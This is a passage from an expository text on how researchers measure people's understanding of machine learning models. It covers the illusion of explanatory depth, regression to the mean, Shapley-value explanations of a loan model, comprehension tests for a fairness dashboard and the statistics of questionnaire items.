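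After failing to explain a zipper, people may sensibly conclude that if they overestimated their understanding of something so simple, they probably overestimated their understanding of snow as well. Or they may have learned what the researcher means by understanding, and now apply a stricter standard to everything. Either way, their lower rating for snow could be more accurate than the first one, even though explaining a zipper didn't show them any particular gap in their knowledge of snow.

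This is a problem for anyone who uses the procedure to study a machine learning model. Suppose Anna writes an explanation of the loan model and her rating falls from 5 to 4. Her rating might have fallen just as far if she had spent the same ten minutes explaining a zipper, so the drop alone doesn't show that she found a gap in her understanding of the model.

People also rate their understanding lower when the wording makes clear that the question is about mechanism. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* (2024), which reports this result, suggests that people often hear a question about mechanism as one about use. In its example, someone trying to connect a phone to a wireless speaker asks "How does this work?" She wants to know which button to press, and an explanation of short-range radio wouldn't help.

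If so, ratings in the original experiments may have dropped partly because participants read the same question in two ways. A participant might first give herself a 6 for how well she can work a zipper, then, after having to write about teeth and wedges, a 3 for how well she knows the mechanism, and both ratings would be accurate. Rozenblit and Keil trained participants on the scale to prevent this, but people may have slipped back into the everyday sense of the words while rating 48 items in a row. Similarly, a loan officer who says she understands "how the model works" may mean that she knows where to enter the applicant's income and how to read the result.

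Myers and Chater (2026), in *Is the “Theory-theory” of Understanding a Mistake?*, raise a more radical objection. They doubt that understanding consists of theories stored in the head, and propose that people exercise it in interaction. On this view, a rating cannot be a report on a stored explanation, because there may be none. A tailor who can free any jammed zipper by handling it may write a poor explanation of how zippers work. A fall in her rating afterwards cannot settle whether she had overestimated her understanding, because that depends on whether the written explanation was a fair test of it.

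### Regression to the mean

Ratings also vary by chance. Someone who gives herself a 7 today might say 6 tomorrow without having learned or forgotten anything. This produces regression to the mean: when two measures do not correlate perfectly, people with an extreme value on one usually have a less extreme value on the other.

Haaf, Cruz and Giacobello (2026), in *Imprecision Can Promote Illusions of Understanding*, work through an example about height. Suppose parents and their adult children both average 68.2 inches, with standard deviations of 2 and 2.8 inches and a correlation of 0.5. The best straight line for predicting a child's height then has a slope of 0.5 × 2.8 / 2 = 0.7. For a parent of 70.2 inches, one standard deviation above average, it predicts a child of

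68.2 + 0.7 × (70.2 − 68.2) = 69.6 inches

which is only half a standard deviation above average.

The same calculation works for ratings. Suppose a group rates its understanding twice, with an average of 4.75 and the same spread both times, and the two sets of ratings correlate at 0.6. The expected second ratings are:

for people who first said 7: 4.75 + 0.6 × (7 − 4.75) = 6.1

for people who first said 3: 4.75 + 0.6 × (3 − 4.75) = 3.7

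The most confident people's ratings fall by almost a point and the least confident people's ratings rise, though nobody has explained anything and the group's average has not changed. A researcher who followed only the confident people would report an illusion that isn't there. The same would happen if she asked each participant to explain the four devices he had rated highest. But if she chooses the people and the devices without looking at the first ratings, regression to the mean should not lower the average. It is therefore a poor explanation for the basic drop that Rozenblit and Keil reported, but it is a good reason to be suspicious of results about subgroups.

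Keil returned to the subject in April 2026. In *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil (2026) argue that scientists usually believe they understand more than they do. One of their examples is regression to the mean, which researchers think they understand. They write that it occurs "universally" when two paired measures are not perfectly correlated. In their paragraph on the illusion of explanatory depth, they say the illusion may play a role in the Dunning-Kruger effect, the tendency of non-experts to overestimate their skills. They add that some of "this effect" is due to regression, though researchers disagree about how much. "This effect" most naturally means the Dunning-Kruger effect, but it is easy to misread as the illusion of explanatory depth.

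Regression to the mean is a more serious problem there, because researchers often group people by their test scores and then look at how well each group thought it had done. Some of the lowest scorers were unlucky. Since self-estimates correlate only loosely with scores, this group's estimates will be closer to average than its scores, and the group will look overconfident even if low skill doesn't distort people's judgment.

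Several psychologists published replies. Kellen and Spektor (2026), in *Scientific Misunderstanding*, deny that regression to the mean is universal. They call it a property of certain joint distributions and point out that in others, values move away from the mean. They also deny that it explains anything, because saying that scores changed "because of regression" only restates that they changed. Haaf and colleagues think the essay did not explain the statistics properly, and they note remedies such as multilevel models, which can estimate individual change more appropriately than a raw comparison of two scores.

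Both sides are partly right about whether regression to the mean is universal. A straight line fitted to two imperfectly correlated measures always predicts a value that is less extreme in standard deviations, as in the example about height. But real averages need not lie on a straight line. This matters for self-ratings, which stop at 1 and 7 and often don't follow a bell curve. To find out how much ratings drift on their own, a researcher should have some people rate their understanding twice with nothing relevant in between.

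The commentators also objected to the word "illusion". Kellen and Spektor could find no difference in the essay between having an illusion and being wrong. Haaf and colleagues asked whether one should judge an illusion against the true explanation or against the true level of uncertainty. Because every explanation is incomplete, Heck (2026), in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, would reserve the word for people who ignore evidence against their explanation or do not know how limited it is. He is writing about scientists, but the distinction is useful for zippers too. A person who knows half the mechanism and gives herself a 4 has no illusion. If she gives herself a 6 and lowers it to 3 after failing to explain the device, she had an illusion but gave it up when she met evidence against it.

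### How Shapley values divide up a prediction

Chromik and colleagues asked whether the illusion also affects people who read explanations of a machine learning model. They chose a common form of feature attribution based on Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide a team's winnings fairly among its members. In this case, the features take the place of the team members, and each is assigned a share of the difference between the model's output for one applicant and its average output.

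For example, a hypothetical model could predict a borrower's risk of default from two features: whether his credit report has a negative item and whether he has three or more dependants.

| Negative item on credit report | Three or more dependants | Predicted risk |
|---|---|---|
| no | no | 8% |
| yes | no | 40% |
| no | yes | 0% |
| yes | yes | 80% |

If the four kinds of borrower are equally common, the average prediction is 32%. Ben has a negative item and three children, so the model predicts 80% for him. The difference of 48 percentage points has to be divided between those two features.

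To find each share, one starts from the average and reveals Ben's features one at a time. Suppose the negative item comes first. Borrowers with a negative item have an average prediction of (40 + 80) / 2 = 60%, so this feature adds 28 points. Revealing the three children then takes the prediction from 60% to 80%, which adds 20. In the other order, borrowers with three or more dependants average (0 + 80) / 2 = 40%, so the children add 8 points and the negative item adds the remaining 40. A feature's Shapley value is its average contribution over all the orders:

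negative item: (28 + 40) / 2 = 34 points

dependants: (20 + 8) / 2 = 14 points

The two values add up to 48, as they should. With more features the principle is the same. If n is the number of features and v(S) is the average prediction when one knows only the features in the set S, the Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that does not contain i. The second bracket is what feature i adds once the features in S are known, and the first is the share of all possible orders in which exactly those features come before it. Seven features have 5,040 orders, so a computer does the work. Chromik and colleagues used SHAP, a widely used program for this purpose. It guarantees that the values add up to the prediction's distance from the average, and that a feature with no effect on the prediction gets zero.

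Ben's explanation now shows that his children raised his predicted risk by 14 points, which is a correct Shapley value. But for someone with a clean credit report, having three or more dependants lowers the predicted risk from 8% to 0%. The two features interact, meaning that the effect of one depends on the other, and a single number per feature can't show this. A reader could easily conclude, wrongly, that the model predicts a higher risk for anyone with a large family. Chromik and colleagues suspected that such explanations would encourage an illusion of understanding, because a reader who knows which features the model uses and has seen their effects on a few applicants may think she knows how it treats everyone.

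### A loan model with 384 possible applicants

For the experiment, Chromik and colleagues used records of 614 loan requests to train and test a random forest, a model made up of many decision trees. Each tree applies a series of tests to the applicant's details and makes a prediction, and the forest combines the predictions by majority vote. Their forest had 100 trees and was right about 83% of the requests they had held back for testing. Nobody can follow 100 trees at once, but the model's entire behaviour would fit on a few printed sheets of paper. It used only seven features, five with two possible values, one with three and one with four, so it could tell apart at most 2⁵ × 3 × 4 = 384 kinds of applicant.

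Participants acted as private lenders on an online platform. They saw a table of 16 loan requests, each with the model's predicted risk. Red shading marked values that raised the prediction and blue shading marked values that lowered it, with stronger colours for larger Shapley values. Participants could load new sets of 16 requests, or invent an applicant and see the model's prediction.

Forty participants came from a university mailing list and were each supervised over a video call, while another 107 did the study online by themselves. The online group began with five minutes of predictions without explanations. Both groups then explored the explanations for up to ten minutes, wrote 50 to 100 words on how the model behaves, answered eight questions about its predictions, and saw their results next to the right answers and the Shapley values. After each step, they rated their understanding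 on a 7-point scale. Level 1 meant being able to name the features and what the model predicts, level 4 meant understanding the features' relative importance, and level 7 meant knowing the effect of each value and the possible interactions.

| Average rating after... | Supervised | Online |
|---|---|---|
| seeing predictions only | not asked | 4.33 |
| exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| writing an explanation | 3.95 | 4.61 |
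| answering eight questions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| seeing the results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The online participants thought the explanations helped, since their average rating rose from 4.33 to 4.75. But everyone saw the explanations second, so some of the rise may come from spending more time with the model.

In the supervised group, writing an explanation lowered ratings from 4.60 to 3.95, much as it had for zippers. The drop is a little over half a standard deviation, close to the figure for the original experiments. Online, neither writing an explanation nor answering the questions made a significant difference to ratings, which fell only when people saw their results.

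Chromik and colleagues think the online participants relied on quick impressions and did not realise how incomplete their understanding was. The online participants spent 3.8 minutes exploring the explanations and 6.7 minutes writing, compared with 9.8 and 10.9 minutes in the supervised group. This interpretation is plausible, but the researchers did not assign people to the two groups at random, and the groups differed in background as well as supervision. People may also find it harder to give themselves a high mark in front of a researcher who has just watched them struggle to write 50 words.

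Six supervised participants thought aloud as they worked, and their comments suggest what went wrong. One decided early on that credit history affected the prediction regardless of the other features, then found an exception after calling up more requests. All six noticed that features interacted, but they often misjudged how much. Some assumed that if two dependants had a certain effect, more dependants would have a larger one, and called the model illogical when it did not behave that way. They understood the explanations of individual predictions but had trouble working out which of them were typical.

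### Three right answers out of eight

In six of the eight questions, participants saw an applicant and chose one of five ranges for the predicted risk, from 0–20% to 81–100%. In the other two, they picked the applicant with the highest or lowest risk out of three. Someone who guesses at random can expect 6 × 1/5 + 2 × 1/3 ≈ 1.87 right answers (Chromik and colleagues give 1.86). The supervised group averaged 2.85 and the online group 2.66. Both beat guessing, but not by much. With the correction for a baseline used earlier for Anna's predictions, the online score is

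(2.66 − 1.87) / (8 − 1.87) ≈ 0.13

or about an eighth of what there was to gain.

Random guessing is also a lenient baseline. The model's predictions for the six applicants were 0%, 11%, 29%, 68%, 69% and 100%. Two of these fall in the range 0–20% and two in 61–80%, so a person who always chose one of those ranges would get two right. If she guessed randomly on the other two questions, she could expect 2.67 right answers in total, the same as the online average.

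The online participants had still learned something. Chromik and colleagues also measured how far the answers to the six questions were from the truth. The online group was off by 1.22 ranges on average and the supervised group by 1.07, compared with 1.7 for random guessing. Choosing the same range every time would give an average error of at least 1.5. So participants had a rough idea of who was a high risk and who was a low one, but could rarely place an applicant in the correct range.

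The results screen showed participants only the less flattering of these two measures, the number of the eight requests they had predicted "like the AI". An answer one range off counted as a failure. If the screen had shown "on average, you were about one range off", ratings might have fallen less, although everyone's understanding would have been the same. The size of the final drop therefore depends on how hard the researchers made the test and how they described the score.

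The questions did not fit the rating scale well either. Someone who rates herself 4 claims to know which features matter more than others, but not how each value affects the prediction or how the features interact. She would need to know these things to place an applicant in the right fifth of the prediction scale. Suppose Anna has correctly noticed that credit history matters most, gives herself a 4, gets three questions right and lowers her rating to 3. Her first rating may have been the accurate one. Chromik and colleagues did not ask participants to rank the features, so they cannot say how many people were in Anna's position.

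### Finding out what a drop means

63% of the supervised participants and 72% of the online ones ended with a lower rating than they had given after exploring the explanations. Chromik and colleagues conclude that these participants had experienced the illusion of explanatory depth. Since the group averages also fell and the test scores were poor, many people had probably expected to do better than they did. The study cannot show how much of the drop in ratings came from participants discovering gaps in their knowledge of this particular model.

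Comparison groups could help show how much of a drop in ratings is specific to the loan model. After exploring the model, a third of the participants could explain it in writing, a third could explain how a zipper works, and a third could spend the same time on an unrelated task that involves no explaining. All of them would then rate their understanding of the loan model again. If the average rating fell by 0.7 in the first group, 0.5 in the second and 0.1 in the third, the 0.1 would be drift, including any regression to the mean. Another 0.4 would come from trying to explain anything at all, and only the remaining 0.2 would be specific to the loan model. These figures are invented, but the results for zippers and snow suggest that the effect of trying to explain anything at all could be large.

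Even a drop specific to the model would not show that the lower ratings were better. They would be better if they came closer to what people could do, or if they distinguished more reliably between those who understood the model and those who did not. Researchers can check the second by correlating the earlier and later ratings with scores on a task that participants have not yet seen marked. In Lawson's study, the correlation between people's ratings of their knowledge of bicycles and their mistakes became stronger after the drawing task in one group (from −0.43 to −0.48) but weaker in the other two (from −0.36 to −0.32 and from −0.35 to −0.29).

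## Comprehension questions: from texts to a fairness tool

If self-ratings are a weak guide to what people know, researchers can instead ask people questions about the model and grade their answers. Psychologists have used this method for decades to test how well people understand texts. They found that two questions about the same text can measure different things, and that rewriting the text may raise scores on one but not the other.

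### Remembering a text and picturing what it describes

Much of this research builds on a theory of comprehension that the psychologist Walter Kintsch published in 1988. According to the theory, readers form two mental representations of a text. The textbase records what the text states. The situation model is an integrated picture of what the text describes, and it combines those statements with the reader's knowledge and inferences.

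Even building the textbase requires some inference. Kintsch and Rawson describe how readers turn sentences into propositions, small units of meaning, and connect the ones that refer to the same concept. The wording often, but not always, signals these connections. Suppose a bank sends an applicant called Carl this explanation: "The model rejected your application. Your income is 28,000. The threshold is 30,000." It doesn't state that the threshold applies to income, so Carl has to infer this.

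Asking Carl what the threshold is would test his textbase, since he could repeat the number without knowing what it is for. Asking whether the model would approve someone who earns 25,000 would test his situation model, because to answer he must have worked out that the threshold is a minimum income.

Terfloth, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Dual Nature*, separately scored a similar pair of abilities, which they call knowing that and knowing how. Trained explainers described the board game Quarto! to 104 students without the game on the table. One group heard mainly about the pieces, the board and the rules, another mainly about strategy, and a third heard how the two fit together. The third group did no better than the others on knowing that, but it scored higher on knowing how than the other two groups taken together (p = 0.03). That difference accounted for only about 4.5%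 of the variation in scores. If they had tested only knowing that, Terfloth and colleagues would have concluded that the way of explaining made no difference.

### When a clearer text helps

In *Are Good Texts Always Better?*, McNamara, Kintsch and colleagues (1996) varied the text as well as the questions. In their first experiment, junior high school students read one of three versions of a biology text, wrote down what they remembered, answered questions and sorted key words into groups. Students did better with a text that was coherent as a whole, and with one that explained more.

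The second experiment used four versions of a text to vary local coherence (the links between neighbouring sentences) separately from global coherence (the links between each part and the overall theme). Students who knew little about the subject benefited from a more coherent text. Students who knew more did better with the least coherent one, but mainly on tasks that required a situation model, such as drawing inferences, solving problems and sorting the key words. They did not have the same advantage in free recall or on questions about what the text stated.

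McNamara and colleagues think that gaps in a text make knowledgeable readers work out the missing connections, which improves their situation model. Readers without that knowledge cannot fill the gaps, so the text is worse for them. *How Less Clarity Could Improve Active Processing* (Mercado, 2022) applies this idea to editing educational texts. Editors might leave out some words like "therefore" so that students make the connection themselves, but only after considering what those students already know.

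Readers of model explanations also differ in background. A loan officer will fill the gap in Carl's letter without noticing it, but a first-time applicant may not. One research team could test a longer, fully connected letter on applicants and find that it helps, while another tests it on loan officers with what-if questions and finds that it doesn't, and both could be right. We don't know whether gaps would help loan officers, since these students were reading about biology and the result may not carry over to explanations of software.

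### How well readers judge their own comprehension

Reading researchers have also compared people's judgments of their comprehension with their test scores. *Teachers’ monitoring of students’ text comprehension* describes the usual experiment, in which people read several texts, rate how well they understood each one and then take a test. For each person, the researcher takes all pairs of texts and checks whether she also scored higher on the text that she rated higher. Leaving out ties, a common measure of agreement is

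gamma = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / (all pairs counted)

Five texts make ten pairs. If Anna's ratings put seven pairs in the right order and three in the wrong order, her gamma is (7 − 3) / 10 = 0.4. Random ratings would give 0 on average.

For adults, one well-known figure is 0.27, which means that ratings put about 64 of every 100 pairs in the right order, compared with 50 by chance. Children have scored zero or lower. *Cross-linguistic effects of pre-reading prediction, cue encoding, and retrieval interval* (2026) reports averages across studies of 0.25 to 0.27. In their meta-analysis *How accurately can learners discriminate their comprehension of texts?* (2020), Prinz, Golke and Wittwer found an average correlation of 0.24 for readers who had no special help. In a later meta-analysis, *Mind the Gap Between Comprehension and Metacomprehension* (2022), Yang,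 Zhao and colleagues also describe learners as strikingly poor at monitoring their comprehension.

These figures from the reading studies measure whether one person can tell what she has understood well from what she has understood badly, whereas Lawson's correlations for bicycles compared people with one another. A reviewer of a loan model needs this ability to know which parts of the model to go back to. She could have it and still be overconfident about everything, because gamma depends only on the order of her ratings, not on how high they are.

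People judge their own comprehension more accurately if they first write down keywords for each text some time after reading it. When adults did this before rating their comprehension, gamma rose to about 0.70, which means their ratings put about 85 in 100 pairs of texts in the right order. For sixth-graders, gamma rose to about 0.40. This is plausibly because memory of the exact wording has faded by then, so the keywords reflect what readers still know about the content.

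Readers may also have the wrong test in mind. In *The effects of comprehension-test expectancies on metacomprehension accuracy*, Griffin, Wiley and Thiede found that when people were told nothing about the test, their judgments predicted their scores on memory questions better than on comprehension questions. These readers seem to rate how well they will remember a text rather than how well they understood it. Researchers who ask people to rate their own understanding of a model could reduce this problem by showing them a sample question first.

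### Adequate for what?

In *What Understanding Is For* (April 2026), Motz, Magliano and colleagues argued that the questions in a test of understanding should depend on what the person needs the understanding for. They were replying to the essay in which Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil accused scientists of overrating their own understanding. McNamara, who led the 1996 experiments, is one of the four authors.

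Motz and colleagues start with a debate in their own field from the early 1990s, when reading researchers disagreed about which inferences a reader must make to comprehend a text. They think the question couldn't be answered without specifying the reader's purpose, because someone who wants to enjoy a story needs different inferences from someone who has to summarise it for a court. They believe Shiffrin and colleagues make the same mistake by measuring all understanding against a complete causal explanation. By that standard everyone understands everything only partially, so pointing out that someone's understanding is partial doesn't show what they should improve. Motz and colleagues would ask whether a statistician understands what regression provides under certain assumptions and for a certain purpose, rather than whether she understands regression.

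They also cite an experiment by Jonas and Kording, who had complete access to a microprocessor's mechanism and still did not reach a satisfying account of it. On this view, more detail would not have helped without a question to answer. This is a useful warning for work on neural networks, where a researcher can read every parameter.

Motz and colleagues think some understandings are better than others. They accept that a well-connected situation model may be more useful than one with unresolved contradictions. They also accept that a person's understanding is partial when her knowledge is too narrow for what she wants to do with it. So on this account, people can still have illusions of understanding, because they can think their understanding is adequate when it isn't.

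This seems right for the clerk who has the loan rule on a card, because his job is known in advance and a researcher can write questions to match it. It is less helpful for the reviewers Doshi-Velez and Kim had in mind, because their purpose is to notice whatever may be wrong with a model, and a researcher can't tell from that which questions to write.

### A test for a fairness tool

*Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, published in September 2026, uses questions written for a more definite purpose. The researchers had built FairAware, a dashboard that shows how fairly a program suggests job vacancies to job seekers, and they wanted to know whether people without technical training understood it. They used data on 10,000 invented job seekers so that they could plant disadvantages and know the right answers. For example, they gave women two fewer skills on average.

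FairAware uses four measures of fairness. The impact ratio divides a group's rate of suggestions by the rate of the most privileged group. If the program suggests a vacancy to 10% of men and 7.5% of women, the ratio for women is 7.5 / 10 = 0.75, and people commonly treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of discrimination. Group balance compares a group's rate with the average rate. Consistency is the share of similar candidates who get the same suggestion. What-if fairness depends on how many suggestions would change if, say, a candidate's gender were different. The dashboard converts all four to a common scale and combines them into an overall fairness score, with weights the user can adjust.

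The test had nine questions worth 12.5 marks:

| Type of question | Share of marks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fact | 16% | What does an impact ratio of 0.75 mean? |
| Simulation | 36% | Group balance changes from 1.3% to −20% and nothing else changes. What happens to the overall score of 77%? |
| Articulation | 48% | Explain in your own words what an overall score of 78% means and how it comes about. |

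The answer to the simulation example is "decrease", which a participant can work out without arithmetic if she knows that a balance of zero is ideal and that all four measures feed into the score. For the articulation example, graders used a rubric to give half a mark each for mentioning that the score indicates overall fairness, that higher is better, that it includes the four measures and that it depends on their weights. They took off half a mark for anything wrong. Two researchers independently graded a tenth of the open answers, with substantial agreement (weighted kappa of 0.73), and one of them graded the rest.

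About 72% of the marks involved the overall score, because the researchers regard it as the dashboard's central concept. A team that cared more about the definitions of the four measures, which accounted for 16% of the marks, might have given the same participants quite different scores.

Seventy people, half human resources staff and half job seekers, took part online for a little over an hour. After a nine-minute tutorial, they took the test. They then spent about 17 minutes using the dashboard to find the most disadvantaged group on an attribute of their choice, set weights that matched their own idea of fairness, and look for a cause of the disadvantage. Finally, they took the test again and rated their understanding.

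The median score rose from 39.6% to 43.2%, a small but statistically significant improvement. Some of it may have come from seeing the questions a second time, since nobody took the test twice without using the dashboard in between. Human resources staff did no better than job seekers.

Self-ratings correlated at only 0.26 with the second test. They correlated more strongly with how familiar people felt with fairness measures beforehand (0.51) and how mentally taxing they found the tasks (−0.43), but neither was significantly related to test scores. So people seem to have felt they understood the dashboard when the measures were familiar and the tasks were less taxing.

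The rating questions may have lowered the correlation somewhat. Two of the four were about whether participants knew how to use the tool, and one of these began with an acknowledgment that they might not understand exactly how it works. A person could truthfully agree with both and still fail the test.

In the first task, 42 of the 70 participants correctly named the most disadvantaged group. Another 14 gave unclear answers, mostly by naming an attribute such as gender instead of a group such as women, and 14 were wrong. Neither test scores nor self-ratings predicted success, but spending longer on the task did. The researchers point out that the dashboard shows at a glance which groups fare worst, so a user can pick one without knowing what the measures mean. With only 70 participants, they could easily have missed a modest link between test scores and success, but their explanation fits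 how the tool works.

By Motz and colleagues' standard, these 42 people understood the dashboard well enough to identify a group, but that does not make them ready to choose the weights, which means deciding how much each measure should count. Testing staff on identifying a group would therefore not show a company whether they are ready to choose the weights.

The researchers made a mistake about one of the measures. Their discussion gives the belief that a high impact ratio means the algorithm is fair as an example of a false belief. By their own definition, this belief is more or less correct, because a low ratio suggests discrimination. The mistake did not get into the marking scheme, but it is a good reason to have somebody else check a marking scheme.

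### Recognising an answer and producing one

The first two questions on the test allow a direct comparison of formats. One was multiple choice and asked what an impact ratio of 0.75 means. The next asked participants to explain the impact ratio, along with consistency, in their own words. On the first test, the answers about the impact ratio came out as follows:

| Marks for own explanation | Chose the correct option | Chose a wrong option or "I don't know" |
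|---|---|---|
| full | 18 | 11 |
| half | 6 | 2 |
| none | 16 | 17 |

Of the 40 people who chose the correct option, 16 then got no marks for their own explanation. They could still see the options while they wrote, and every option mentioned groups. Mentioning groups in the explanation was worth half the marks.

Some of these 16 may have guessed correctly. There were four options apart from "I don't know", so if everyone who did not know the answer had picked one of the four at random, about one would have been right for every three who were wrong. Since 26 people chose wrongly, that implies about nine lucky guesses. This figure is rough because wrong options are rarely equally tempting, but it suggests that guessing does not account for all 16. The others may have recognised an answer that they could not produce, or not bothered to write one.

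The table also includes 11 people who missed the multiple-choice question but got full marks for their explanation. To get full marks, they had to mention that the measure concerns groups and compares them with the most privileged one, but they did not have to interpret 0.75, which was all the multiple-choice question tested. A person can know what a ratio compares and still misread the number, or the other way round. The gap between the formats is therefore partly a difference in what the questions tested. To isolate the effect of format, a researcher would have to require the same fact in both.

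### What an explanation leaves out

All the questions so far have answers that participants could know. Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, added questions about information that an explanation does not contain. They showed 200 people explanations of one of two simple models. For each explanation, participants judged one statement about something it conveyed and one about something it left open, and reported how confident they were.

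One kind of explanation was the counterfactual, the smallest change to the input that would have led to the desired output. An applicant with no missed payments and an income of 28,000 would be told, "You would have been approved with an income of 30,000." This explanation mentions income only because the applicant's income was too low, but a reader might take it to mean that the model gives income more importance than missed payments.

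The others were feature importance, a picture of the decision surface (a map of which inputs lead to which output) and the structure of the model. People understood feature importance and the decision surface best, but they also drew unsupported conclusions from these two most often. They found counterfactuals and the model's structure harder to follow but were misled by them less. The false conclusions came from the readers, since all the explanations were faithful to the models.

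People who correctly identified what an explanation conveyed were more confident than those who did not. But when an explanation left information out, people who wrongly thought they had that information were more confident than those who saw that it was missing. The study compares only four kinds of explanation, so it doesn't establish that making an explanation easier to read causes over-interpretation. People may simply infer more from feature importance than from a counterfactual.

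Still, a test should include some questions to which the right answer is "the explanation does not settle this". Researchers can easily leave these out by accident. Suppose a researcher asks whether Carl, who earns 28,000, would get the loan if he earned 31,000. She knows that Carl has never missed a payment, so she marks "yes" as correct. But Carl's letter did not mention payments, so a reader who has seen only the letter cannot know whether the model would also have rejected him for his payment record, and a careful reader who answers "I can't tell" loses the mark.

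### Choosing the items

Questionnaire designers usually write far more items than they need and discard the bad ones. In *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI*, Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2025) developed a scale to measure how well people feel they understand a model's features, since an explanation that cites low "income" is clearer than one that cites low "character". They drafted items from earlier research and revised them after interviews with experts, two focus groups of laypeople and a pilot study with 89 participants. They then tested the scale on 1,440 people. It has an eight-item version for numerical features and a nine-item version for categorical ones. As they make clear, the scale measures perceived understanding, and participants did not have to show that they knew what a feature meant.

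Schuff, Adel and Vu (July 2026), in *Perceived System Predictability*, similarly developed a questionnaire to measure people's feeling that they can predict a system. They began with 60 statements, such as "I can tell which responses the system will likely give", and kept 40 after six experts judged some irrelevant or unclear. Then 25 people rated the statements, and most of them also paraphrased each one and explained their rating so the researchers could see which statements people misread. This left 12 statements, which 200 people used to rate a fictional program that sorts coloured shapes into two classes. The final questionnaire has six statements.

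For the last cut, they used statistics that apply to any test. For questions with right answers, item difficulty is the share of people who answer correctly, so a high difficulty means an easy item. The multiple-choice question about the impact ratio had a difficulty of 40/70 = 0.57. An item that everybody or nobody gets right cannot distinguish between people. For ratings, difficulty is how far up the scale the average answer lies, and the six statements ranged from 0.65 to 0.72.

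Item discrimination is the correlation between an item and the total score, usually calculated without that item. If people who do well on the rest of a test do no better than others on one question, that question is probably badly worded or tests something else. The six statements had very high values, between 0.84 and 0.90.

A researcher can calculate Cronbach's alpha, the measure of internal consistency mentioned earlier for the satisfaction questionnaire, from the number of items k and their average correlation r with one another, if all items count equally:

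alpha = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Schuff and colleagues' six statements had an average correlation of 0.804, so

alpha = 6 × 0.804 / (1 + 5 × 0.804) = 4.824 / 5.02 ≈ 0.96

Alpha also rises with the number of items. Twenty items with an average correlation of only 0.3 would reach 6 / 6.7 ≈ 0.90. A high alpha can therefore mean that the items measure the same thing closely, or just that there are many of them. Here the items do measure the same thing closely, which is unsurprising because the short list includes two statements as similar as "the system behaves in a predictable manner" and "there is a consistent pattern in the system's behavior".

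### Consistent ratings, poor predictions

In a second study, Schuff and colleagues tested whether people who feel able to predict a system actually can. Another 200 participants saw 20 short restaurant reviews, each labeled positive or negative by a simple program that adds up scores for individual words. The program made systematic mistakes, for instance with "not". Participants predicted how it would label new sentences and then filled in the questionnaire.

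Alpha was 0.87 this time, which corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.54. It was probably lower than in the first study because that study included programs designed to be very predictable or very unpredictable, which spreads out people's ratings and raises the correlations between items. Most researchers would still be happy to report 0.87. The correlation between people's ratings and the correctness of their predictions was 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero.

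Other results support this. Adding random noise to the word scores made people's predictions worse but did not significantly lower their ratings, although the groups that saw the noisy versions had only 25 people each. Participants who saw the word scores as a heatmap gave higher ratings than those who saw them as a bar chart, but they did not predict any better.

Schuff and colleagues nevertheless report that ratings predict correctness, while correctness does not predict ratings. A correlation has no direction, but this claim comes from two more elaborate analyses that hold different things constant. In the analysis of correctness, people who trusted the program more made worse predictions. They also tended to rate the program as more predictable, so trust may hide a weak positive link between ratings and correctness. Even if this link exists, we can learn almost nothing about how well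 a participant predicts from her questionnaire score alone.

In the study with coloured shapes, people's ratings did respond to how predictable the program was, and the version they saw accounted for about a quarter of the variation in those ratings. Schuff and colleagues suspect that restaurant reviews are different because people can judge the reviews themselves and mistake that ability for knowledge of the program, an example of the illusion of explanatory depth. If so, the questionnaire may work worst for models that do familiar tasks, such as language models.

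Questions with right answers can have the opposite problem of agreeing too little. In the table of answers about the impact ratio, the correlation between the multiple-choice question and people's own explanations is only 0.13, and in the second test it is 0.17. These two questions hardly agreed even though they were about the same measure and one was directly below the other, whereas six statements about a feeling correlated at 0.80. A researcher who discarded every item that did not agree with the rest would get a very consistent questionnaire but might lose the questions that reveal gaps in people's knowledge.

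### Can tests for different models share a scale?

The researchers who built the test for the fairness tool warn that its scores cannot be compared directly with those from other questionnaires, and they call for standardization. For example, if people scored 43% on this test and 60% on a test for a loan model, the difference would not show that they understood the loan model better.

Schools face a similar difficulty when this year's exam has different questions from last year's. One solution is to repeat some of last year's questions. If this year's pupils do as well as last year's on the repeated questions but worse on the rest, the new questions are probably harder. But a question about the impact ratio makes no sense in a test on a loan model, so the two tests have no questions in common.

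Another possible solution is to give both tests to the same people. This works for school exams that cover the same subject, because a lower average on one exam means that its questions are harder. With two models, a lower average could mean either that the questions are harder or that the model is harder to understand, and a researcher cannot tell which from the scores alone. The researcher could include the same number of questions about facts, simulations and explanations in each test. But predicting what happens to a weighted average and predicting a rejection for low income are both simulation questions, and the only known way to find out whether they are equally hard is to ask people to answer them.

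Self-rating questionnaires avoid this problem, since statements like those of Schuff and colleagues mention only "the system" and fit a loan model as well as a chatbot. That makes them convenient for comparing models, but they compare people's feelings. People may also apply different standards to the same statement. Someone who gives a chatbot a 5 for predictability may mean something much looser than when she gives a calculator a 5.

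Motz and colleagues would not expect a common scale, because they deny that all situation models can be ranked on a single dimension independent of purpose. If they are right, standardization can help most where the purpose is the same. For example, two banks could ask their clerks to predict whether their own bank's model would accept each of the same 100 applicants, and compare how many clerks get at least 90 right. The result would show which bank's clerks are ready to advise customers. It might not show which clerks understand their bank's model better, because a model that rejects almost everybody is easier to predict.

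## Rule sets: does a model's complexity predict how well people follow it?

Two models can be compared by counting their parts, even though people's scores on questions about each model are not comparable. A loan model with four rules has twice as many rules as one with two, regardless of who reads them. Doshi-Velez and Kim accepted such counts as a substitute for experiments with people, if someone had first checked the counts against people's performance. Psychologists and computer scientists have run this check on artificial categories, rule sets and program code.

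### Counting the parts of a model

*Visualizing Rule Sets* (2021) lists common measures of a rule set's complexity: the number of features, rules, conditions in the longest rule, and values a feature can take, and how much the rules overlap. For a decision tree, researchers count the questions about applicants or the leaves (the endpoints, which each correspond to a decision), or they measure the depth, which is the most questions needed to decide on any one applicant. For a neural network, they usually count the parameters.

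The loan model that approves applicants with no missed payments and an income of at least 30,000 uses two features and two conditions. As a tree, it splits first on missed payments and then, if there are none, on income, so it has two splits, three leaves and a depth of 2.

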